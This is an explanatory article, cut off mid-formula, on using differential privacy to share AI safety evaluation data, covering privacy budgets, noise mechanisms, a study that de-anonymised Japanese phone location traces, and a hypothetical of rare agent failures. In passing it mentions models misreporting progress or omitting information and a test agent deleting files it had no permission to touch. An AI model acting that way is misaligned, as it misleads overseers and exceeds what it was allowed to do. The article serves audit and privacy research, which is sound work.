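# Differential privacy and the sharing of AI safety evaluation data: when noise hides the failures auditors look for

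## What auditors ask for and what a privacy budget does

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for releasing statistics about a set of records without exposing the people behind them. A release meets the standard if it would be much the same with or without any one person's data. In practice, the data holder achieves this by adding random noise to the results. Computer scientists defined the standard in 2006, and the US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and the Wikimedia Foundation have since used it. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) cites a survey that found at least 42 deployments.

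AI developers hold records that outsiders want to examine for signs of danger, including chatbot conversations, safety test logs, and transcripts of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Much of this material is sensitive, and differential privacy is a leading proposal for sharing it. An auditor here is anyone outside the developer who checks its safety claims, and how well differential privacy works depends on what the auditor is looking for. Some auditors want a rate over many thousands of records. Others want the few records in which something went wrong, and the noise that differential privacy adds may hide those completely even when it barely changes a rate.

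### The records and who wants them

Usage statistics describe what people do with a released model. In spring 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let three outside groups design studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a Stanford laboratory asked what kinds of work people hand over, and found that more than half of the conversations involved delegating something consequential. An Oxford laboratory studied how users' feelings relate to the model's behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, estimated how much time coding agents save. These are questions about proportions, and the researchers received categories and the share of conversations in each, without seeing the conversations themselves.

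An evaluation log records the task the tester set, the steps the model took and the score it received. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, mostly reports average pass rates, but its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* cautions that these averages can hide important detail. One run can fill dozens of pages with the agent's commentary and its tool calls, the commands it uses to operate other software. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, institute staff went through 6,390 transcripts looking for refusals, faulty tool use and distinctive ways of failing. This review can change how a score is interpreted, because a failure caused by a bug in the test software reveals nothing about the agent's abilities. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds a use closer to safety, checking whether a model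 misreports its progress or leaves out important information. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has contributed to a joint paper with the AI Security Institute and other evaluators on how to do this kind of review.

A red-team transcript records a person or a program trying to make a model misbehave. An auditor who wants to check that a developer's safeguards work needs to know which attacks the testers tried, how much effort they spent and which attacks succeeded. A count of successful attacks is a poor substitute for these details, because an attack that anyone could copy from a web forum matters much more than one that took an expert a week.

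Those who ask for evaluation data range from university laboratories to regulators with legal powers. The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including the power to request information and access to the models, began on 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further and call for a profession of private auditors with "deep, secure access to non-public information". They define four levels of assurance, from the best of current practice to a level at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. An auditor trying to rule out deception can hardly accept statistics that the company itself compiled, with or without noise.

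### What the holder wants to protect

The first people to protect are users, who tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages. The first harm listed in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) is someone linking a named person to such a conversation, for instance one about a bankruptcy. Red-teamers have a similar interest in privacy. Their job is to type things they may not want attached to their names, and a practised attacker's style may be recognisable across transcripts.

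Holders also guard things that have little to do with individuals. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, list system security and the value of intellectual property among companies' legitimate reasons for refusing access. Test questions also have to stay secret, because a developer that obtains them can train its model on them, after which the scores mean little. In that case the holder may be the auditor. Some content is dangerous no matter who reads it, such as instructions for making a pathogen or a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. When Anthropic shared results with its three partners, it altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the open-ended categories in each study because they described how users had got around safeguards.

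Differential privacy was designed for people like the users and the red-teamers, each of whom contributes a small part of a large dataset. It does much less for the rest of the list. Suppose a developer treats its model's refusal rate on chemistry questions, 40 per cent, as a trade secret. That rate is a fact about the whole dataset, and noise sized to hide one person is meant to preserve such facts. A secret test question appears in every run of the test, so hiding any single run does not hide the question. A noised table of counts does leave out hazardous instructions, but it also leaves out everything else in the transcript. Beers and Toner accordingly list differential privacy as one tool among several, alongside secure enclaves, hardware that runs agreed code on encrypted data so that neither party sees the other's material.

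### The definition

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one unit of data. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ = 0, this is the original form, called pure differential privacy. Because D and D′ can be swapped, adding or removing one unit of data can raise or lower the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1, and almost 3,000 for ε = 8.

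The factor limits how sure an attacker can become that a particular person's data is in the dataset. Suppose an attacker knows every record except one and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain colleague's conversation is in there. After a release with ε = 0.1, the attacker can be at most 52.5 per cent sure that it is. The limit rises to 73 per cent at ε = 1 and 98 per cent at ε = 4. These are worst cases, and a real attacker usually knows far less. The strength of the definition is that the limit holds whatever other databases the attacker can consult.

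NIST's draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) defines privacy to mean that anything a release lets others learn about a person, they could have learned without that person's data. As the guidelines explain, this does not stop people from drawing conclusions about each other. If a study shows that most nurses who use a chatbot ask it about drug doses, a hospital manager may suspect a particular nurse of doing so, and may suspect it equally whether or not that nurse's conversations were in the study.

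The second number, δ, is an allowance for outright failure. Near and Darais illustrate it with a procedure that picks one person at random out of n and publishes that person's data with no noise. This satisfies the definition as long as δ is larger than 1/n. For a study of 250,000 conversations, 1/n is 0.000004, so the δ of 0.00001 that many deployments report would on paper permit the holder to publish a randomly chosen conversation in full. A sensible holder therefore sets δ far below 1/n, or uses one of several variants of the definition that rule out this kind of failure. Results under those variants can be converted into (ε, δ) form, but the same result converts to many pairs, and the holder can choose a flattering one to report. For example, a single guarantee in one common variant, zero-concentrated differential privacy, converts to both ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01 and ε = 4.39 with δ =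 10⁻²⁰.

Everything above depends on the privacy unit, which is what counts as one unit of data. Near and Darais consider this choice in many ways more important than ε. In their example, one customer bought 610 of the 632 spiced lattes a coffee stand sold in a month. If the unit is a single purchase, the guarantee hides whether that customer bought 610 or 611, but an observer may still be able to tell that the number was above 200 and not below 30.

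The same thing happens with a red-teamer who has written 400 transcripts. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each transcript adds up to ε = 40 for the person, which is close to no guarantee. To protect the person at ε = 0.1, the holder must either multiply the noise by 400 or discard most of that person's work, for example by keeping ten transcripts and multiplying the noise by ten. Near and Darais recommend treating everything one user contributed as the default unit of protection. That suits chat logs but fits automated test logs rather badly, since they may contain no private individual.

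Privacy losses from successive releases of the same data add up, a property called composition. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each use at most ε = 1 in total, which is why people call ε a budget. Questions about separate groups of people use less of it. If each user belongs to only one country, a table of counts for every country uses no more than the count for a single country. But auditors tend to ask follow-up questions about the same records, and each one uses more of the budget. Once the total reaches the data holder's limit, the holder must either refuse further questions or accept weaker privacy. LinkedIn runs a query service for marketers this way, with ε = 0.15 for each query and a cap on each analyst's monthly total. Two analysts who pool their answers have two budgets' worth of information, so a per-analyst cap also relies on analysts not colluding.

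**Post-processing** a noised result, without going back to the raw data, uses no more of the privacy budget. An auditor can turn counts into rates, draw charts or feed the table to another AI model without weakening the privacy guarantee. For the same reason, auditors cannot recover detail that the noise removed unless they have other information to combine with the published table. Noise can also push a small count below zero, and an analyst who rounds all the negative values up to zero introduces an upward bias.

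### Adding the noise

The standard way to release a count is the Laplace mechanism. The holder computes the true count and adds a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise, which sets the width of the peak, is the count's sensitivity divided by ε. Sensitivity is the most that one unit of data could change the count.

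Suppose that 1,200 of a chatbot's 10,000 users have asked it for medical advice, and the holder publishes this number with ε = 1 and one user as the unit. One user can change the count by at most 1, so the scale of the noise is 1. The published figure might be 1,201 or 1,198, and 95 per cent of the time it will lie within 3 of the true count. The guarantee holds because adding one user moves the peak of the noise curve by at most 1, which changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε.

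If the holder had counted conversations instead and allowed each user to contribute up to 20, the sensitivity would be 20 and the 95 per cent margin would be 60. The margin does not depend on the size of the true count in either case. An error of 3 in a count of 1,200 is trivial. The detection limit, which is the smallest count that can be distinguished from noise of a given size, is calculated separately.

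Randomised response is older and doesn't require anyone to hold the true answers. Each user's device answers a yes/no question truthfully with a known probability p, and otherwise reports the result of a fair coin toss. If p = 1/2, a user whose true answer is yes reports yes three times out of four, and a user whose true answer is no reports yes one time out of four, so any single yes is deniable. The ratio between those probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

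The reports are biased as they stand, but in a known way, and a simple estimator corrects them. If y is the share of yes reports, the estimate of the true share is

(y − (1 − p)/2) / p,

which for p = 1/2 comes to 2y − 1/2. With the same 10,000 users, 1,200 of whom have asked for medical advice, one expects 900 yes reports from those 1,200 and 2,200 from the other 8,800. That makes 3,100 in all, or y = 0.31, and the formula returns 0.12, which is correct. In an actual survey the coins would not fall so neatly. The 95 per cent margin on the estimate is about 170 users, whereas the Laplace mechanism at the same ε would keep it below 3. With a million users the margin under randomised response grows to about 1,700, while the Laplace margin does not grow at all. As a share of the users the larger survey is still more precise, at 0.17 percentage points instead of 1.7.

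What the extra noise buys is freedom from having to trust anyone. The Laplace example belongs to central differential privacy, in which a trusted holder keeps the raw records and adds noise only to what it releases. Users have to trust that holder with everything. A break-in that leaks the raw records makes the guarantee worthless, as Near and Darais point out. Randomised response belongs to local differential privacy, in which each record is already random before anyone collects it. (Geo-indistinguishability, a guarantee for locations that weakens with distance, often works in this local way too.)

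| | Central | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the true records | The holder | Only the user's own device |
| Whom users must trust | The holder, its staff and its security | The software on the device |
| 95% margin on a count among 10,000 users at ε ≈ 1.1 | Under 3 | About 170 |
| Whom an auditor must trust | The holder, to count honestly and add no more noise than it declares | The users' devices, to answer as programmed |

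The privacy literature gives the last row less attention than it deserves here. Designers of these systems worry about a nosy recipient, but an auditor worries about a dishonest data holder, and the definition of differential privacy doesn't require the holder to start from the true count. Local collection would let an auditor gather answers directly, but only to questions that a user's device can answer. The developer or its contractors already hold the evaluation logs and red-team transcripts, so the central model is the natural choice for that data, and the auditor still has to trust the holder.

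### Minimum sizes

Many data holders use a simpler rule and publish a group only if it contains at least a set number of records or people. The best-known formal version is k-anonymity, which requires every record in a published table to match at least k − 1 others on the attributes that could identify someone, such as age and postcode. Anthropic's three studies used a threshold like this, dropping any category with too few conversations or accounts. Such rules do not satisfy differential privacy. If the minimum is 50 and a group has 49 members, adding one person changes the chance of publication from zero to certainty, which no finite ε allows.

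Readers can also work out suppressed figures from the published ones. In Anthropic's example, 70 per cent of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 per cent show medium, so the one missing conversation must have shown high frustration. The company does not count this as a harm unless it exposes someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes a more aggressive attack, in which the attacker plants conversations to extract what real users said. Anthropic considers this possible but wildly impractical, and *CLIOPATRA* objects that the protection then depends on the attack being impractical. A differential privacy guarantee would hold no matter how many records the attacker planted.

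### The budgets that organisations choose

The definition does not set a value for ε, and official guidance does little to settle it. In the 2023 draft, Near and Darais report a consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. They add that many deployments use values between 1 and 20, and that the upper end of this range has not always given meaningful privacy in experiments, though much depends on the situation. In March 2025, NIST replaced the draft with a final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). Co-author Gary Howarth said in NIST's announcement that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". He also observed that small groups stand out more and may need more noise, which would make them harder to study.

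Practice varies widely. The figures below come from *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a blog post that privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines started in 2021 and has kept updating.

| Deployment | ε | Privacy unit |
|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia, one-off release on Russian editors | 0.1 | One editor's activity on one project from one country in a month |
| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | 0.2 | A user |
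| Google, pandemic mobility reports | 2.64 | A user's data for a day |
| Apple, popular emojis (local) | 4 | A user's data for a day |
| Israel's Ministry of Health, births in 2014 | 9.98 | A birth |
| Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration, human trafficking | 12 | A victim |
| Apple, newly typed words (local) | 16 | A user's data for a day |
| LinkedIn, marketing queries | 34.9 | A user's data for a month, per analyst |

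The factor e^ε rises from 1.1 at the top of the table to about a million billion at the bottom. A guarantee at the bottom rules out almost nothing in the worst case, although the noise may still hinder an ordinary snoop. The most sensitive data do not get the smallest ε, as the trafficking release has an ε sixty times that of the broadband map.

The values in the column can't be ranked directly, though, because their units differ. Ted compares a process that uses a budget of ε = 0.2 for each user's day with one that uses ε = 3 for each user's month. The daily process protects any single day better, but over thirty days its budget adds up to 6, so by simple addition it protects the month worse. Where the noise is added also matters. When Google collects new words from its Android keyboard, the local guarantee is a weak ε = 10, but the guarantee against a reader of the results is ε = 0.32 because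 the system mixes many people's contributions before anyone sees them.

Published values can also be wrong or vague. A paper on sharing data from smart electricity meters gave ε = 0.843 after adjusting for the analysts' use of only a sample of customers. Ted found that the paper had used the wrong formula for this adjustment and that the right one gives 4.72, or 6.8 if the sampling method does not qualify for the adjustment. Google has said only that ε is "in the hundreds" for one of its text-selection models, without naming the unit.

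An auditor who receives a noised table with only a value of ε therefore knows little about it. Nanayakkara and colleagues drew up a standard card for describing a deployment, with three tiers of openness. The lowest tier requires only basic facts such as the data's purpose and publisher. The middle tier adds the privacy unit and the values of ε and δ, and the highest adds who has to trust whom, how the budget adds up over repeated releases and how it is divided among analysts. Harvard researchers have since opened a public registry of deployments, which Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* describes as mainly for practitioners. In an audit that runs over several months and many queries, only the highest tier would give the auditor enough information to work out how many more queries the budget allows.

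## Location traces of 100,000 people in Japan

The effect of a value of ε is hard to judge until someone applies it to real data and measures the result. Researchers have done this many times with location traces, the lists of places and times that phones and taxis record. Location traces are a useful comparison for chat logs and red-team transcripts because, in all three, each person contributes many related records. They are also easier to reason about, because noise moves a point on a map by a distance that anyone can picture.

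In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026) undid the anonymisation of a public dataset covering 100,000 phone users and then tested whether noise would have protected it better.

### Recovering the city and the dates

*YJMob100K* (Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues, 2024) presents the dataset, which follows 100,000 people through one Japanese urban area for 75 days. It records locations as cells on a 200 by 200 grid instead of coordinates, and numbers the days from 0 to 74 instead of giving dates. The protection depended on keeping the grid's location and the date of day 0 secret.

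Mishra and colleagues identified the city by comparing the density of records on the grid with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. The publishers might have flipped or rotated the grid, so the researchers tried it in eight orientations. They grouped the cells into 25 blocks of 40 by 40 to keep single busy cells from distorting the comparison, then computed a rank correlation, which equals 1 when two maps order the blocks identically from most to least crowded. With the grid flipped and given a quarter turn, Nagoya's score was close to 1 and clearly higher than those of the other nine cities. Pintér (2024), in *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, had already used density to identify the area, so this result confirmed earlier work.

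The new step was to find the grid's exact position. The authors shifted the grid a little at a time until the correlation stopped improving. They call the result metre-level, which refers only to the grid's alignment. Each record still gives only a cell about 500 metres across, in a grid that spans about 100 kilometres in each direction.

They worked out the calendar dates from people's routines. On most days, activity in the ten busiest residential cells peaked sharply in the morning and evening, and on the rest it rose and fell gently. The days without sharp peaks usually came in pairs with five working days between them, from which they inferred that day 0 was a Sunday. Five more such days fell on weekdays (days 1, 8, 29, 37 and 50). They searched the Japanese holiday calendar from 2015 to 2024 for holidays with that spacing and found only one match, with day 0 on 15 September 2019. Day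 37, a Tuesday, was the public holiday for the emperor's enthronement ceremony.

Other events fit the same dates. Residential activity was lowest on day 27, which would be 12 October 2019, when Typhoon Hagibis struck Japan. Peaks at an exhibition centre matched its events calendar, and the largest coincided with a motor show that drew about 205,900 visitors. (The paper's table also marks an ordinary Wednesday, day 59, as a non-working day, and the authors do not explain why. With this much other evidence, it hardly matters.)

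### How few points single a person out

With the real map and calendar restored, an attacker can compare the traces with anything else they know about a person, such as a dated photograph or a receipt. To measure how much the attacker would need to know, Mishra and colleagues picked users at random, drew a few points (each a cell and a time) from each user's trace, and counted how many people in the dataset shared all of them. One point was enough to single out about 13 per cent of users, two points about 97 per cent, and three points nearly everyone. If the attacker knows the times only roughly, two points single out one user in 75 to 90 per cent of cases.

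Routine places identify users almost as well. The authors took a user's home to be the cell with the most records between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and their workplace to be the cell with the most records between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. About 68 per cent of users had a home and workplace pair that no other user shared. Adding the next most visited place raised this to about 91 per cent, and adding one more, to about 98 per cent.

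These figures describe uniqueness among 100,000 people, but Nagoya has more than two million. A pair of home and work cells that fits one user in the dataset may fit several other people in the city, so an attacker who doesn't know whether the target is in the dataset can't be sure of a match. But a colleague or an ex-partner may well know which phone service the target uses. For ethical reasons, the authors did not try to link any trace to a name, and they reported their findings to the dataset's publishers and Japan's data protection authority.

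Some records were rare simply because they included cells that few people visited. About 2,000 users visited at least one cell that nobody else in the dataset visited, and about 11,000 visited at least one with ten or fewer visitors.

### Noise that weakens with distance

The first protection the authors tried was geo-indistinguishability. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, designed it for people who want to ask a service for nearby restaurants without revealing exactly where they are. Ordinary differential privacy fits that situation badly. It would make any given report almost equally likely wherever the user was standing, and the service would then have nothing to go on. Andrés and colleagues therefore let the guarantee weaken with distance. A mechanism M satisfies ε-geo-indistinguishability if, for any two locations x and x′ and any set S of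 possible reports,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two locations. Someone who sees the report can hardly distinguish two addresses on the same street, but can easily tell Paris from London. (The same definition works for any data with a distance, such as texts compared by meaning, and then goes by the name of metric privacy.)

In this definition, ε is measured per unit of distance, so its values are not directly comparable to the ε values of ordinary differential privacy. An ε of 0.1 per metre is the same as 100 per kilometre. To choose ε, a user picks a radius r and a privacy level ℓ for that radius, then sets ε = ℓ/r.

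The standard way to meet the definition is the planar Laplace mechanism, a two-dimensional version of the Laplace noise used for counts. The probability of reporting a particular point falls off exponentially with its distance from the true location, in proportion to e^(−ε × distance). To draw such a point, the user's device does the following:

1. It picks a direction at random, with all directions equally likely.
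2. It picks a random number p between 0 and 1 and finds the distance r for which 1 − (1 + εr)e^(−εr) equals p.
3. It reports the point that lies at distance r from the true location in the chosen direction.

The formula in step 2 gives the probability that the reported point lies within r of the true one. The distance between the two points follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1/ε, so the mean distance is 2/ε.

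Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017), in *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?*, calculated how far geo-indistinguishability moves a user's reported location from the true one. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the user's location down to two equally likely places 200 metres apart. Limiting the attacker to at most a 60 per cent chance of guessing correctly after seeing the report is fairly modest protection, but it requires an ε of about 2 per kilometre. The reported location is then 1 kilometre from the true one on average, and more than 2.3 kilometres away 5 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough for a weather forecast but not for finding the nearest café. A level of ℓ = 0.01 within 100 metres, which would be strong protection by the standards of ordinary differential privacy, would move the reported location by 20 kilometres on average.

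Oya and colleagues explain that locations need so much more noise than counts because a single reported location depends entirely on one person. If the device has data on which places are popular, it can somewhat reduce the displacement from the true location by moving each noised point to a more plausible spot. In their tests, this cut the mean displacement by 37 to 47 per cent, but the 95th-percentile displacement fell by only 10 to 21 per cent.

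Mishra and colleagues applied planar Laplace noise to every point in the Japanese traces, with ε set for a radius of 1 kilometre. They do not state the privacy level ℓ. If it was ln 2, a common choice for strong protection, the mean displacement was about 2.9 kilometres. Nagoya was still the best match of the ten cities. This is unsurprising, because the comparison used blocks about 20 kilometres across, and a displacement of 3 kilometres leaves most records in their original block.

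The authors count this as a weakness of the noise. That seems too harsh, since differential privacy is not meant to hide facts about the whole group, and a publisher who wants to hide the city needs another method. Their test of home locations is more worrying. They inferred each user's home again from the noised traces and measured how far it had moved. That distance grew as they increased the radius, but they describe the growth as limited, so the noise hid homes less well than its size would suggest.

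### Randomised response over a grid of cells

The second protection was generalised randomised response, which extends the yes/no version to a question with k possible answers. Here the answers are the grid cells. Each device reports its true cell with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the other k − 1 cells at random. Each wrong cell has a probability of 1 / (e^ε + k − 1). The ratio of the two probabilities is e^ε, so every report satisfies local differential privacy. Distance plays no part, and a user in central Nagoya is as likely to report a cell in the hills as the one next door.

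When k is large, a device seldom reports the true cell. Mishra and colleagues do not give the value of k for this test. If they used the full 200 by 200 grid, k would be 40,000, and a device would report the true cell about 0.02 per cent of the time at ε = 2 and about 1 per cent at ε = 6. With a coarser grid of 1,000 cells, the figures would rise to 0.7 and 29 per cent.

The researchers ran this on every point for a range of ε. They measured how often they could still find a user's home and workplace, and how far the population map for each time slot differed from the true map after the standard correction for the known bias. At ε of 2 or less, they found home and work substantially less often, but the map was badly distorted. At ε of 6 or more, the map was mostly right again, but the rate of finding home and work had climbed back towards its original level. They found no setting that gave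 both privacy and a usable map.

The distortion at low ε arises because so few reports are true. If all 100,000 users report once and k is 40,000, only about 18 reports are true at ε = 2, and the correction has to reconstruct the city from those and a uniform scatter of false ones. At ε = 6, about 1,000 reports are true. It is less obvious why homes become visible again at that point, since 99 per cent of the reports are still false.

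The authors also shuffled the cell labels separately for each user to destroy the geography. The correlation with Nagoya fell to 40 per cent, but Nagoya still came first by more than ten percentage points. This result is hard to reconcile with the described method, since independent shuffles for 100,000 users should flatten the combined map almost completely, so it deserves less weight than the other two tests. The shuffled data was of little use for anything else.

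### Why repeated visits defeat the noise

People go home every night, so a trace records them there repeatedly. There are 16 half-hour slots between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., or 1,200 over 75 nights. Suppose a user's phone produces a record from the home cell in half of these slots. The attacker then sees 600 noised reports of the same place.

Under generalised randomised response at ε = 6, about 6 of the 600 reports will contain the true home cell. The other 594 scatter over nearly 40,000 cells, and any one of those cells rarely comes up even three times, so the attacker can find the home by looking for the most frequent cell. At ε = 2, the expected number of true reports is 0.1, and the home doesn't stand out from the cells that come up twice by chance. These estimates fit what Mishra and colleagues observed at the two ends of their range.

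Planar Laplace noise has the same problem. The displacements point in random directions, so they tend to cancel when the attacker averages the reports. With ε = ln 2 per kilometre, a single report is typically about 3 kilometres off, but the average of 600 reports is typically within 150 metres of the true home, less than the width of a cell.

Composition describes this loss formally. Andrés and colleagues show that if a device adds noise to n points independently, and each report satisfies ε-geo-indistinguishability, the whole set satisfies only nε-geo-indistinguishability. They conclude that the technique suits small numbers of points. For randomised response, a person's 600 reports add up to ε = 3,600 if each has ε = 6, and to ε = 1,200 if each has ε = 2. Both totals are too large to formally guarantee any privacy, even though the simple attack fails at ε = 2. The sum is an upper limit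 on the loss, and at ε = 2 the actual loss is far lower because true reports are so rare.

The same reasoning applies whenever someone adds noise record by record to data in which people repeat the same behavior. A chatbot user who asks about one illness every week for a year is in much the same position as the commuter who sleeps in the same cell every night.

### Protecting a point or a person

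Mishra and colleagues conclude that current mechanisms are "fundamentally ill-equipped" to protect rich traces without severely reducing their usefulness. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they tried to release whole traces by adding noise to each point and assumed there was no trusted data holder. They left out PrivTrace, which generates artificial traces under differential privacy, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of cells. A trusted holder who publishes only statistics has better options, although protecting a person still requires much more noise than protecting a point.

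*Towards Standardized Mobility Reports with User-Level Privacy* (2022) measures the difference directly. Its authors added Laplace noise to the number of visits to each area, once with a single trip as the privacy unit and once with everything a person contributed. They expressed the error as the average distance each visit would have to move to turn the noised map back into the true one. The figures below are for ε = 1.

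| Dataset | Users | Most trips by one user | Error, trip as unit | Error, person as unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geolife, GPS traces mostly from Beijing | 182 | 2,153 | 354 m | 17,142 m |
| Madrid travel survey | 75,208 | 20 | 19 m | 202 m |
| Simulated traffic in Berlin | 378,759 | 16 | 1.2 m | 10 m |

In Geolife, the noise has to cover the removal of a user with 2,153 trips from a dataset of only 182 people. The study area there is roughly 60 kilometres across, so an error of 17 kilometres leaves little of the map. Berlin has a great many users and none with more than 16 trips, and the map survives almost untouched even when the guarantee covers the whole person. An ε of 1 can therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on how many people contribute and how unequally. (The authors gave each statistic its own budget of ε = 1, so a full report with many statistics would use more in total.)

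Even in the large datasets, some statistics were inaccurate. With a person as the unit, the total number of trips was correct to two decimal places in both Madrid and Berlin, but the number of trips between each pair of areas had an error of 1.96 in Madrid and 1.44 in Berlin, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 2 is the worst possible. Madrid has 1,259 areas and so more than a million possible pairs, most of which have few trips or none.

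The usual way to handle unequal contributions is to cap them, here by keeping a random sample of each user's trips. The authors found that even a strict cap changed the overall map only slightly, and it greatly reduced the noise. They had expected this because most people keep returning to the same few places. The cap suits a planner who wants to know where the crowds are, but the sampling may discard a single unusual trip that someone else is looking for, even before any noise is added.

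Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *What Does The Crowd Say About You?*, found a similar gap in hourly passenger counts from the London transport network. At ε = 1, noise that hid one visit to a station in one hour caused a mean relative error of 0.1, so the published counts were off by about 10 per cent on average. But that noise gave almost no protection against an attacker trying to reconstruct a passenger's habits over a week. Hiding everything a passenger did at one station during the week raised the error to 12.8. Hiding everything at all stations raised it to 709, because the calculation allowed for a passenger who is in every station during every hour. Sizing the noise to the most active real passenger, who made 224 reports, reduced the error to 16.7, but such a limit depends on the data and may itself reveal information.

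Pyrgelis and colleagues say that under one of their better compromises, a station with 100 people would appear to have 1,200. The example is a little misleading because noise of this kind doesn't grow with the count. A high average relative error comes mostly from quiet stations and hours, and a station with 10,000 passengers might look normal in the same release.

### What earlier studies counted as useful

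Soon after geo-indistinguishability appeared, researchers found a gap between its guarantee and its practical effect. In *Differentially Private Location Privacy in Practice*, Primault, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014) added planar Laplace noise to the traces of 61 people from Geolife and 536 taxis in San Francisco, then looked for places where each person repeatedly spent an hour or more. At the strongest setting, which displaces points by 1.4 kilometres on average, they recovered 61 per cent of these places in Geolife and 71 per cent for the taxis.

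Their measure of recovery favours the attacker because it counts a real place as recovered if it is the closest real place to one the attacker inferred, however far apart the two are. At the strongest setting, only 20 to 25 per cent of the inferred places were within 200 metres of a real one.

The re-identification test is more convincing. An attacker who already knew each person's true places tried to match them to the noised traces. This succeeded for 63 per cent of the Geolife users at the strongest privacy setting and 90 per cent at the weakest, while random guessing among 61 people would succeed less than 2 per cent of the time. The rates for taxi drivers were 6 to 10 per cent, because the drivers go to the same airport and company car park.

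Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018), in *Metric-based local differential privacy for statistical applications*, asked whether distance-based noise at least does better than randomised response. They took 750 check-ins from a square of central Paris 4.5 kilometres wide, divided it into 900 cells, and tuned each method so that the mean displacement was 450 metres. They then estimated the true distribution from the noised reports and measured how far the estimate was from the real one, in metres. Distance-based noise did much better. Randomised response occasionally moves a reported location to the far side of the square, and a few such reports make the estimated distribution much less accurate.

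They compared the methods at the same mean displacement, 450 metres. To keep displacement that low, randomised response had to run at ε = 8.2, which means reporting the true cell about 81 per cent of the time. With distance-based noise, a device reports the true cell roughly 6 per cent of the time. In this test, distance-based noise therefore gave the better map and also hid the exact cell far more often. Alvim and colleagues claim this advantage for statistics in which a near miss is better than a distant one. It doesn't carry over to asking whether a person was in one particular building, because reporting the house next door is then as wrong as reporting one far away.

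Researchers are still improving distance-based noise. In *DISTA-LP*, Oluwole, Liu and colleagues (2026) use an optimisation program to choose the probability of each possible report, so that reports stay as useful as the guarantee allows. They report a lower average loss of usefulness than with plain Laplace noise on the road networks of Rome, New York and London.

These studies all report a cost in "utility", but they mean different things by it.

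| Study | What counted as useful | About a group or one person |
|---|---|---|
| Primault and colleagues | Share of returned restaurants that really were within 500 metres | One person |
| Pyrgelis and colleagues | Relative error of headcounts by place and hour | Group |
| Alvim and colleagues | Distance between the true and the estimated distribution of check-ins | Group |
| *Towards Standardized Mobility Reports with User-Level Privacy* | Errors in trip totals, visits, flows and typical travel range | Group |
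| Mishra and colleagues | Difference between the true and the estimated population map | Group |

Four of the five studies measured an aggregate. The exception was Primault and colleagues, who found that 92 per cent of the restaurants returned at their strongest privacy setting were useless to the user. None of the five tested whether an analyst could find a rare record after the noise was added.

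Roughly 2,000 users in the Japanese data visited a cell that nobody else visited. A rough calculation for these users, again assuming 40,000 cells, uses generalised randomised response at ε = 6, where the population map was mostly right. If all 100,000 users report at the same moment, a cell receives between two and three false reports on average. The one person who is really there has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. An analyst looking at that cell will therefore see practically the same thing whether or not the visit happened.

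## A million test runs with a hundred failures

This section uses simple arithmetic on a hypothetical example to show when a rare record can still be detected after noise is added. A company puts a new AI agent through 1,000,000 automated test runs. In 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000, the agent does something seriously wrong, such as deleting files it had no permission to touch. The company wants to publish the result under differential privacy, with one run as the privacy unit.

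### Noise added to the total

Under central differential privacy, the company counts the failures and adds Laplace noise to the count. The standard deviation of that noise, a measure of its typical size, is √2/ε. At ε = 1 this is about 1.4, and the published total might be 99 or 102. At ε = 0.04, an extremely strict budget, it is about 35, and the published total falls between 25 and 175 about 95 per cent of the time. An auditor can still tell that something went wrong, because the noise would turn a true count of zero into 100 or more only about 1 per cent of the time.

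The total is therefore safe at any privacy budget a company is likely to choose, but the auditor can't learn from it which tasks went wrong or what the agent did in them.

### Noise added to each run

Suppose instead that the runs took place on customers' computers, and the customers will not share their logs. Each computer can use randomised response, which means it reports the true result of a run with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite result otherwise. At ε = 1 the report is true 73 per cent of the time.

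The auditor then receives about 269,000 reports of failure. Only 73 of them come from the 100 real failures, and the rest are successes that a computer randomly misreported. If the agent had never failed, the expected number of reports would be 46 lower, but chance typically moves the actual number by about 440 in either direction.

After the standard correction for bias, the total from n runs has a standard deviation of

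√n × e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1),

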